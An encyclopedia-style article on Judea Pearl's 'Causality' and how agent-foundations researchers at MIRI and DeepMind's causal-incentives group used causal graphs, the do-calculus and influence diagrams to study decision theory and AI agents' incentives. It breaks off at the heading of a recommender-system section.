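# Judea Pearl's "Causality" in AI alignment and agent-foundations reading

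## What the book teaches: causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals (2000–2009)

*Causality: Models, Reasoning, and Inference*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets out a mathematical theory of cause and effect. Cambridge University Press published it in 2000, and a second edition followed in 2009. Pearl gives exact meanings to statements about what an action will cause and about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. He also works out when data can settle such statements. He wrote the book for statisticians, philosophers, and health and social scientists as well as AI researchers. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have since used the theory to analyse how an AI agent's decisions affect the world and which of those effects serve its objective.

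Pearl is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and won the 2011 Turing Award for his work in computing. His 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, treated causal language as a convenient way to organise patterns of probability. In the *Preface to the First Edition* of *Causality*, Pearl says he came to hold the opposite view, that causal relationships are basic and probabilities arise from them. The ten original chapters cover probability and graphs, the inference of causes from data, the effects of actions and plans, structural models in economics, Simpson's paradox, counterfactuals, imperfect experiments, and what it means for one event to have caused another. The second edition updates all ten and adds chapter 11, which according to the *Preface to the Second Edition* addresses points that readers and reviewers had found puzzling or objectionable.

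### Graphs and equations

A causal graph is a diagram without loops in which arrows between variables represent direct causal influence. In an example Pearl uses repeatedly, the season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The graph has five variables and five arrows. The absent arrows matter as much as those present. Leaving out an arrow from season to slipperiness means claiming that the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables.

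A structural causal model (SCM) adds to the graph one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes (its "parents") and an unobserved background term. In the notation of Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, each equation has the form vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, u), where paᵢ stands for the parents' values and u for the background, and a probability distribution P(u) covers the uncertainty about the background. If the background terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

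P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

For the pavement this gives P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). If each variable has two possible values, this factorised version needs 11 separate numbers, while an unrestricted table of the joint distribution needs 31.

Unlike the equations of ordinary algebra, these have a direction. Pearl illustrates this in the book's epilogue, a 1996 public lecture called *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, with a multiplier that feeds an adder, in which Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. Forcing Y to 0 disconnects the multiplier, so Y = 2X no longer holds, Z becomes 1 and X stays the same. Algebraically, the same pair can be rewritten as Y = Z − 1 and X = Y/2. Read as mechanisms, however, these equations describe a different machine, in which forcing Y to 0 makes X equal 0 and has no effect on Z.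 Both machines satisfy the same equations when undisturbed, so only the diagram shows which equation to remove when Y is forced to a value.

Missing arrows also imply that some variables in the data must be independent. A test called d-separation uses the graph alone to determine whether two sets of variables must be independent once a third set is known. It is based on how information passes along three small patterns of arrows.

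- In a chain, rain → wet → slippery, news of rain makes a slippery pavement more likely. To someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet, the news adds nothing.
- In a fork, rain ← season → sprinkler, a running sprinkler is evidence about the season and so about rain. Knowing the season cuts this connection too.
- In a collider, rain → wet ← sprinkler, two causes meet in one effect, and the pattern reverses. Within a given season, rain and sprinkler are independent until someone looks at the pavement. If it is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained.

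The short textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates the collider with two coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. The coins are independent, but given that the bell rang, the chance that the second coin shows heads is two in three, and it rises to certainty if we also learn that the first shows tails. Because a witness's report of the bell is an effect of the collider, conditioning on it also makes the coins dependent, though more weakly if the witness is unreliable.

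A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no effects in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph.

### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases in which X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x from outside. *Graphical Causal Models*, a lecture chapter by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains that conditioning selects part of an existing population, while do() produces a new one. In an SCM, the intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which cuts the arrows into X, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Switching on the sprinkler by hand removes the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the product, so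 a running sprinkler is no longer evidence about the season. Confusing the two quantities gives bad advice. Pearl's example in *Causal, Casual and Curious* is patients who avoid the doctor to make themselves less likely to be ill, which is also relevant to decision theory.

They can differ widely, as in a hypothetical hospital where half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

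| | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 50% | 30% |
| Mild patients | 90% | 80% |
| All patients, as observed | 58% | 70% |
| All patients, under intervention | 70% | 55% |

Treatment helps both severe and mild patients, yet treated patients recover less often than untreated ones because more of them are severe. Four in five treated patients are severe, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. Among untreated patients the proportions are reversed, so the rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%. The population as a whole is half severe and half mild. If an intervention treated everyone, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% would recover, compared with 55% if no one were treated. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, even though the observed rate is 12 points lower among treated patients.

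The calculation is an instance of the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The sum runs over the values z of the adjustment variables Z, here severity. Each group is weighted by its share of the whole population, P(z), rather than its share of those who received x. The formula holds when Z meets the back-door criterion, which requires that no member of Z is an effect of X and that Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such a path carries association that X did not cause. In the hospital example, the only such path is treatment ← severity → recovery.

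The clause about effects of X is easy to overlook. Suppose a different study produced a table with exactly the same numbers, but the third variable was blood pressure at the end of the trial, which the drug had altered. The graph would run treatment → blood pressure → recovery, with another arrow from treatment to recovery. No arrow enters treatment, so there is no back-door path and nothing to adjust for. The raw comparison of 58% with 70% therefore gives the causal effect, and the drug does harm.

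Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, which Pearl traces in his lecture to an observation by Karl Pearson in 1899. His real-world example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1975. Men had the higher admission rate overall, but a breakdown by department showed a slight bias in favour of women, who had applied more to the competitive departments. Pearl complains that statistics had no rule for deciding which breakdown to believe. The back-door criterion provides such a rule if the causal graph is known.

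### The do-calculus

If the hospital never recorded severity, the back-door formula can't be used. The effect can still be calculated from the data in some other way if it is identifiable, which means that any two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution must also have the same effect. The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, consists of three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed data. In each rule, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables, and the condition is a d-separation test on a graph with some arrows deleted.

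- **Rule 1** permits one to drop or add an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
- **Rule 2** permits one to exchange an action for an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. With the outgoing arrows gone, only back-door paths from Z remain, and if nothing passes along them, setting Z and seeing Z have the same bearing on Y.
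- **Rule 3** permits one to drop or add an action. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z(W). Here Z(W) means those members of Z that are not causes, direct or indirect, of anything in W once the arrows into X are gone.

Pearl's showpiece is smoking and lung cancer. In the 1960s the tobacco industry's defenders, the statistician Ronald Fisher among them, held that an unobserved gene might produce both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Nobody can adjust for a gene that nobody has measured. But suppose that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, that the gene does not affect tar directly, and that researchers have measured the tar. No open back-door path then leads from smoking to tar, so Rule 2 gives P(tar | do(smoking)) = P(tar | smoking). The one open back-door path from tar to cancer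 runs through smoking, and adjusting for smoking blocks it. Rules 2 and 3 together license joining the two links:

P(c | do(s)) = Σt P(t | s) Σs′ P(c | t, s′) P(s′)

This is the front-door formula, where s is smoking, t is tar, c is cancer, and s′ runs over all levels of smoking. The right-hand side contains no do() and no term for the gene.

Pearl proved in 1995 that the rules never lead to a false equation, and conjectured that they were also sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved the conjecture in 2006, as did Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Huang and Valtorta had already shown that a particular algorithm returns a formula for every identifiable effect and fails on every other. They then derived each of its steps from Rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability, noting that Rule 1 follows from the other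 two. So if no sequence of steps removes the do(), the graph and the observed distribution do not determine the effect, and finding it requires further assumptions or an experiment.

That guarantee assumes the analyst has the full joint distribution of the measured variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirmed it for that case and several extensions, but also found a case where it fails. Their counterexample has four measured variables and one hidden one. The analyst has only the joint distributions of three pairs of measured variables and wants that of a fourth pair. The three distributions determine the answer uniquely, yet no sequence of do-calculus steps and standard probability manipulations derives it. This limit matters to anyone combining results from studies that measured different things.

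### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Pearl defines it with the same surgery on equations. The value Y would have had if X had been x is the solution for Y in the altered model, with the background terms as they actually were in that case. Those terms are usually unknown, so the computation takes three steps. Abduction infers them from the evidence, action replaces the equation for X, and prediction solves the altered model.

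The book's example is a firing squad. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals. Riflemen A and B both fire if he signals and not otherwise, and either shot is enough to kill. Given that the prisoner is dead, the counterfactual question is whether he would still be dead if A had not fired.

1. Abduction: the prisoner died, so someone fired, so the captain signalled, so the court gave the order.
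2. Action: strike out the equation by which A obeys the captain and put "A does not fire" in its place.
3. Prediction: the order still stands, the captain still signals, B fires, and the prisoner dies.

The steps are the same under uncertainty, and the evidence changes P(u) to P(u | evidence). Suppose, with invented figures, that the court gives the order with probability 0.5, and that A, who is nervous, has a 0.2 chance of firing even without an order. Before anything has happened, an intervention that stops A from firing gives the prisoner a 0.5 chance of survival, since his fate then depends only on the court. If the prisoner has died, the calculation has to take that into account. His probability of dying was 0.6, and cases where the court gave the order account for 0.5 of it. The chance that he would have lived had A held fire is therefore 0.1/0.6, or one in six.

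Counterfactuals need more than a graph and probabilities. Suppose half the patients in a trial die, whether treated or not. The treatment may make no difference to who dies, in which case a patient who died after treatment would also have died without it. Or it may kill half the patients and save the other half, in which case every patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Both possibilities would produce the same results in every trial of this treatment. They differ only in the equations that determine how each individual responds, which is why Pearl builds the theory on structural causal models (SCMs).

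### Where the graph comes from

All of these methods start from a graph. Chapter 2 covers how much of that graph can be recovered from data, which depends on colliders. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply only that X and Z are independent given Y, so passive observation can't tell them apart. The collider X → Y ← Z implies that X and Z are independent until one conditions on Y. If the data show that pattern and there is no hidden common cause, both arrows must point into Y.

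A search procedure can use this. It links every pair of variables that no set of other variables makes independent, orients the colliders, and then orients any other arrows whose reversal would create a loop or a collider that the data do not show. In the pavement example, it recovers three of the five arrows: rain to wetness, sprinkler to wetness, and wetness to slipperiness. It cannot determine the direction of the arrow between season and rain. If there are only two variables and they are dependent, it cannot orient the arrow between them.

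The procedure also assumes that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. Pearl calls this assumption stability, and most other authors call it faithfulness. Suppose each unit of X adds a units to Y, each unit of Y adds b units to Z, and each unit of X also directly adds c units to Z. The total effect of X on Z is ab + c. If c equals −ab, the two effects cancel, X and Z look unrelated, and the search wrongly leaves out the arrow from X to Z. Exact cancellation is improbable when the strengths of the effects are unrelated, but more likely in systems designed to cancel disturbances, such as a thermostat, which holds a room at the same temperature whatever the weather. In a finite sample, a near-cancellation is also hard to distinguish from an exact one.

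In practice, then, researchers mostly draw the graph from what they already believe, and many statisticians object to this. The main alternative to Pearl's approach is the potential-outcomes framework, introduced by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and developed by Donald Rubin in 1974. It defines the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it, only one of which ever occurs. The two schools want to answer the same questions. Guido Imbens, an economist who works with potential outcomes, explains the do-operator in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) much as Pearl does, as the distribution that would result from setting X to a value rather than observing X at that value. Their disagreement is about the graph. Each missing arrow is a claim that an influence is exactly zero, and researchers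 often cannot check it against the data. The hospital table fits the severity graph and the blood-pressure graph equally well, because both connect every pair of the three variables and so imply no testable independence. Choosing between them requires information from outside the table, such as the time of measurement.

Pearl (2009) replies in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal conclusion depends on such assumptions, and that researchers choose only the language in which to state them. Users of potential outcomes state theirs as "ignorability", which means that among patients of equal severity, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how each would fare with or without it. This assumption is no more testable than a missing arrow, and Pearl finds it "rather opaque".

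*The Do-Calculus Revisited* gives an example in which the language made a practical difference. Researchers separating a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable had adopted an ignorability condition that required the same set of background variables to serve for both links in the chain. Pearl draws a graph in which each link needs a different adjustment, and making both adjustments at once introduces bias by conditioning on a collider. Under the standard condition, the direct effect therefore cannot be estimated, although two separate adjustments recover it.

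This is a good argument for writing assumptions as graphs, but it is less useful to someone who doubts a particular graph. Pearl concedes that the front-door derivation does not settle the smoking debate, since either side may deny that tar is the only route from smoking to cancer. In the lecture, he suggests adding the disputed factor and running the test again, even if the graph grows to twenty variables or more. Twenty variables make 190 pairs, and for every unconnected pair someone has to defend the claim that neither variable directly influences the other.

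## How agent-foundations researchers took up Pearl, and which of his books their reading lists name (2010–2022)

An agent comparing its options has to work out what would happen under each, although it will take only one. Pearl's do-operator gives an exact way to do this, which attracted researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making, meant as groundwork for AI alignment. Many of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They wanted to define the best available act for an agent that already has a model of its world, so they had little use for Pearl's methods of estimating effects from data.

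In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010), one of the institute's founders, summarised *Causality* over several pages, including its slippery-pavement example, and called Pearl's arguments for the framework "extremely compelling". Yudkowsky uses "do-calculus" to mean the surgery on the graph, whereas Pearl uses it to mean the set of three rules. Yudkowsky then uses Pearl's graphs to restate an old dispute about rational choice.

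### Newcomb's problem in three formulas

The dispute concerns Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

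Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories of what to do. Each recommends the act a with the highest expected utility, and they differ only in how they compute the expectation. With V for utility, the formulas are:

- Evidential decision theory: E[V | Act = a]
- Causal decision theory: E[V | do(Act = a)]
- Functional decision theory: E[V | do(F = a)]

F is the output of the agent's decision function, the mathematical procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. If the agent has observed something before choosing, evidential and causal decision theory also condition on the observation. Functional decision theory instead makes the observation an input to the function, so an agent that has observed something different intervenes on a different node.

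In the table, p is the probability that the opaque box is full.

| | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Causal | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Functional | $990,000 | $11,000 |

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the evidential figure, which is an arithmetic error.) In the causal graph, the agent's predisposition influences both the act and the prediction. The intervention do(Act = a) cuts the arrow into the act, so p stays the same whichever act the agent considers, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory leaves that arrow intact, so taking one box is good evidence that the agent has a predisposition for which the predictor fills the box. Functional decision theory reaches the same figures as evidential decision theory by intervening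 on F, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction, so setting F changes both.

The arrow from F to the prediction is the addition to Pearl, and Yudkowsky defends it with an example about two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not worked out the answer, and knows only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. In a graph of physical events, full knowledge of the machines' starting states should make their displays independent. If each answer is equally likely, there would then be a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows the first number and the one on Neptune shows the second. But both will show the same number, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents uncertainty about mathematics, and Yudkowsky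 denies that it implies an abstract number physically moves matter.

Timeless decision theory treats the agent's choice in the same way, as the result of a computation that the predictor's model of the agent also runs. Yudkowsky's paper describes the procedure in words and leaves the formal statement for later. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* defines the counterfactual more explicitly, by surgically setting a node in a causal graph. Functional decision theory is a later version of the same idea.

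### Cases that separate the theories

The evidential and functional formulas lead to different choices in a medical case that Yudkowsky adapts from Nozick. In this case, a gene makes people inclined to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, but chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses.

| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

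Most chewers carry the gene, so gum looks deadly to anyone who conditions on the act, much as treatment looked harmful in the hospital example. Under do(chew), the probability of carrying the gene does not change, and gum lowers the risk. Chewing is also the better choice under the functional formula, because setting F does not change who has the gene. Unlike a predictor's forecast, the gene does not depend on a model of the agent's decision function.

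Nozick had challenged those who take one box to say how the two cases differ. Yudkowsky answers that, before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would gladly make a binding promise to take one box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill it. The same person would have no comparable reason to promise to avoid gum.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, constructed a case in which evidential decision theory loses money. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. The demand explains all this, so once the system receives it, paying is conclusive evidence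 that there is no scandal, and evidential decision theory recommends paying. But a system that pays will receive the demand whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100.2 million on average. One that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all of it from the scandal. The causal graph has no arrow from payment to scandal, so do(pay) adds a $100 million loss without making a scandal less likely.

Causal decision theory does badly when two copies of the same deterministic program play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, the causal formula gives 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Both copies therefore defect and get 1, although their choices could never have differed. Soares and Fallenstein add that the players need not be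 exact copies. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperation earns 1.8 on average and defection 1.2. An AI system could face this situation with its own programmers, who know how it works and can often predict it.

Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, set out evidential, causal and timeless decision theory as Bayesian networks and reached the same ranking. That result depends on judging a theory by how well its followers do, a standard that defenders of taking both boxes reject. In a variant where both boxes are transparent, an agent following functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues instead that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so find the large box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply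 that both causal and evidential decision theorists, if warned in advance, would commit to taking one box, and that a theory should recommend what it would have its followers commit to.

Yudkowsky concedes that observation cannot settle this disagreement. An agent sees only the result of the act it performs, and the theories differ about the acts it does not perform. A causal decision theorist can propose a test in which some outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the button for the agent. This is a literal version of Pearl's intervention, and in it taking both boxes does pay $1,000 more. The test does not show whether an ordinary decision resembles such an outside force.

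### Acts and actions

In chapter 4 of *Causality*, Pearl distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside. Observers can predict it from the agent's beliefs and circumstances, and it gives them evidence about the agent's motives. An action is an option seen from inside, while the agent is still deliberating. Because the agent has yet to choose, an action can't be predicted or serve as evidence. Pearl's do() operator represents actions. He attributes Newcomb's paradox and evidential decision theory's other odd results to confusing the two.

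Pearl (2021) keeps to this view in *Causation and Decision Theory*, where he writes expected utility as the causal formula, the sum over outcomes y of P(y | do(x)) U(y). He argues that an agent who conditioned on the act instead would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. Because of Simpson's paradox, a doctor who reasoned this way might prescribe a drug to men and to women but not to patients whose gender was unknown. Pearl holds that structural causal models have settled the argument with evidential decision theory.

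Pearl's methods resolve the barometer example, but Newcomb's problem is harder. The agent sees its choice as an action, which it is free to set, while the predictor sees the same choice as an act, which has causes and can be forecast. The predictor has been right 99 times in 100. Yudkowsky argues that people routinely predict one another's decisions, so a model of the world has to include the causes of those decisions. The node F is an attempt to combine both views in one graph, in which the agent can set F and the predictor's forecast depends on it.

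*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* discusses another diagnosis, from the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. They suggested that everyone should use conditional probabilities, and that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about whether the act counts as an intervention. If something independent of the agent's predisposition fixes the act, conditioning on the act gives the causal answer. Part of the dispute is therefore a factual question about where decisions come from. The predictor's record with agents who also deliberated is evidence that predisposition still influences the act when agents deliberate.

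### The reading lists

All three MIRI papers cite *Causality*, but MIRI's reading list for newcomers appears to name a different book by Pearl. MIRI's 2013 course list had headings for 22 subjects, from cognitive science to category theory, but none for causality. Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which replaced that list, included a book on drawing inferences from probabilistic models of the world. In mid-2015 this was *Probabilistic Graphical Models* by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman. By March 2019 MIRI had replaced it with a book by Pearl.

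MIRI's research guide probably lists Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), not *Causality* as is commonly believed. The best evidence is a reader's copy of the list on Goodreads, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, whose 19 titles include the 1988 book but not *Causality*. The copy seems to come from an intermediate version of the guide, because it still has a discrete mathematics textbook and an anthology on global catastrophic risks that MIRI had dropped by 2019. One reader's copy is weak evidence, but the guide's own heading for the entry, "Probabilistic Inference", also fits the 1988 book better.

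The 1988 book teaches how to represent beliefs as a network and update them on evidence, and it covers d-separation. But it predates Pearl's theory of interventions, which the causal and functional formulas rely on. A student following the guide would have met interventions in its decision theory section, through *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

*Causality* appears in the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The bibliography gives the 2000 edition priority 2, on a scale from 1 (highest) to 5. It lists the book under theoretical background, with texts on game theory, logic and information theory. The annotation recommends it as a precise method AI systems could use to learn causal models and ask counterfactual questions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, listed under foundational work, also has priority 2.

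Other advice to newcomers in 2021 described Pearl's books as the standard texts on causality without recommending a particular one. This advice also drew the objection that inferring causes from correlations requires assuming faithfulness.

MIRI stopped recommending that beginners start with textbooks. Since March 2019, a note in Soares's guide has described the guide as only lightly updated since 2015 and recommended starting with "Embedded Agency", an introduction to MIRI's agent-foundations research. Another note, from June 2022, refers readers to a set of conversations that MIRI published in late 2021 and to the "Alignment Research Field Guide", which covers independent research on alignment and agency.

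### An agent inside the world it models

The decision theories above assume a graph with a node for the agent's choice. The guide illustrates how much this assumes with a short program that represents a whole universe, including an agent that can output One, Two or Three. The agent wrongly believes that Two leads to the best outcome, so it outputs Two and gets the middling one. Three would have been best. But the agent is a fixed part of a fixed program and never outputs Three, so what would have happened if it had is undefined until someone specifies which part of the program to change. The guide concludes that satisfactory theories of counterfactual reasoning "do not yet exist", even for an agent with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of its universe.

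Conditioning on the act does not help. If the agent is certain to output Two, then Three has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a little randomness, so that the agent takes the best act only if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. But conditional on taking the best act, the agent would then conclude that it had been damaged and would pay to have itself reset.

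Logical deduction can mislead the agent too. In an example from *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, each action's utility equals its number, and an agent has worked out that action 7 is worth 7. It then supposes that it will choose action 6. Since it knows that it always maximises utility, it infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7, which is false. Surgery on a causal graph blocks this inference by cutting the connection between the choice and the agent's reasons for it.

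It is hard to decide where to cut the graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer contains transistors and no single object called "the agent's action". A simplified graph can add a node for the action, but it may leave out something that matters. If some choices take more computation than others and the machine can overheat, a model without the transistors may lead to the wrong choice. Deciding where to cut is even harder when the agent runs on several machines at once.

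Functional decision theory moves the cut to a mathematical fact, the output of a function. If a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, a world in which it outputs "defect" on that input is as logically impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a graph of what else would change if a mathematical fact were different. Pearl explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for these logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory and are unsure whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

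### Doing without given variables

Pearl's methods also require someone to choose the variables before drawing any arrows. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, proposed finite factored sets as a way around this. He starts with a finite set of possible worlds and represents it as a combination of independent "factors", so that choosing one value for each factor specifies exactly one world. A variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups, and its history is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. Garrabrant counts a variable X as no later than a variable Y if every factor in X's history is also in Y's.

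This can extract an order from data on only two variables, where the search procedure in *Causality* cannot orient the arrow. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% |

X and Y are dependent binary variables. A third variable, Z, is 0 when X and Y match and 1 when they differ. X is 0 with probability 10%, Z is 0 with probability 10%, and both are 0 with probability 1%, so X and Z are independent. If that independence reflects the underlying structure, the histories of X and Z share no factors. But Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or Z. All of them must therefore be in Y's history, which means X comes before Y.

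Inferring separate histories from independence relies on a version of the faithfulness assumption, which must now hold for variables the analyst has made up as well as those in the data. In 2024, Garrabrant and several colleagues developed the approach further as factored space models, which are meant for variables at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the positions of the objects in it. When some variables are exact functions of others, often no causal graph captures exactly the independences that hold. Factored space models can represent such cases, and the 2024 paper proves a counterpart to the theorem linking d-separation with independence. Neither framework yet has a counterpart to the do-calculus, and neither specifies which part of its world-model an agent should change when it considers a choice it will not make.

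## Causal influence diagrams and agent incentives at DeepMind (2019–2022)

MIRI's researchers used Pearl's graphs to study how an ideal agent should choose. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Tom Everitt and colleagues started from an agent that already maximises an objective, such as a recommender system trained to get clicks. They asked what the agent would benefit from knowing or controlling, and whether a designer could work this out from a diagram before training the system.

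### Adding decisions and utilities to the graph

The diagrams come from decision analysis. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984, with square nodes for decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for utilities and round nodes for everything else. The decision-maker tries to maximise the sum of the utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision, called an information link, means that the decision-maker knows the variable's value when choosing. Analysts used the diagrams to help people decide well, and the arrows did not have to be causal.

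In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) required every arrow in a diagram to represent causal influence in Pearl's sense. In their running example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to maximise a user's fitness. It cannot observe physical activity, but it sees a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the steps. The step count is useful evidence of activity, but the distance estimate adds nothing because the step count d-separates it from fitness. Better tracker firmware would also help the system by making the step count more accurate, while a better distance estimate would not help.

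The causal reading matters most for questions about control. Suppose a decision D sets a variable X, X always equals D, and X determines the utility U. The correct diagram is D → X → U. The diagram X ← D → U gives the same probabilities under every policy, but only the first diagram shows that the agent obtains its utility by controlling X.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams in effect assume causal decision theory, since no information flows backwards from a decision to its causes. This commits them to one side of the dispute over Newcomb's problem. They also assume perfect rationality, which they call "almost always unrealistic" but defend as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach.

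The preprint *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (January 2020) added two more concepts, and a 2021 paper combined the material. By then the work had become a joint project with Oxford. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls discussing Pearl's causal models with Everitt in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre. According to FHI, the two founded a working group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. It became known as the Causal Incentives Working Group.

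### Four concepts and their graphical criteria

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define four properties that a variable X can have in relation to a single decision D, and prove a criterion for each that uses only the graph. The criteria rely on three terms. An observation is requisite if D and the other observations do not d-separate it from the utilities that D can affect. The minimal reduction is the graph left after deleting the information link from every non-requisite observation, such as the distance estimate in the calorie example. A directed path follows the arrows.

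| Property of X | Meaning | The graph admits it if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The best achievable expected utility is higher if the agent observes X before deciding than if it does not | X is not an effect of D, and X is a requisite observation once an arrow from X to D is added |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
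| Value of control | The best achievable expected utility would be higher if the agent could also choose the equation for X | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision, with D itself unchanged | The graph has a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X |

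Value of information and value of control are old ideas from decision analysis, which the 2019 paper called observation and intervention incentives. Value of control includes variables the agent cannot influence. The instrumental control incentive excludes them, so it is a better guide to what an agent will do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later analysis of intention, includes a proof that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, the same path that an instrumental control incentive requires.

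All four criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails a criterion, no choice of equations and probabilities for that graph can produce the incentive. Completeness means that if a graph passes, at least one choice does produce it, so no criterion based on the graph alone could correctly rule out more cases. A pass shows that an incentive is possible, not that it exists or how strong it is. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues suggested, by analogy with a known result about d-separation, that almost all probability distributions would produce an incentive that the graph permits, but they did not prove it.

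The two newer concepts require structural equations as well as a graph with probabilities. Suppose an agent sees a light and earns a reward for pressing the matching button. A switch and a fair coin are both wired to the light. In one version, the light comes on when the switch and the coin match. In another, it follows the coin and ignores the switch. In both versions, the light is on half the time whatever the switch's position, so intervening on the switch leaves the probability of each button press at one half. But in the first version, flipping the switch on any particular occasion would have changed the light and therefore the decision. The switch has a response incentive only in the first version, a difference that the graph and probabilities alone don't capture.

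Everitt and colleagues therefore define the new concepts on a structural causal influence model, which has an equation for every node except the decision. A policy supplies the missing equation and turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which Pearl's counterfactuals are well defined.

### A recommender that changes opinions

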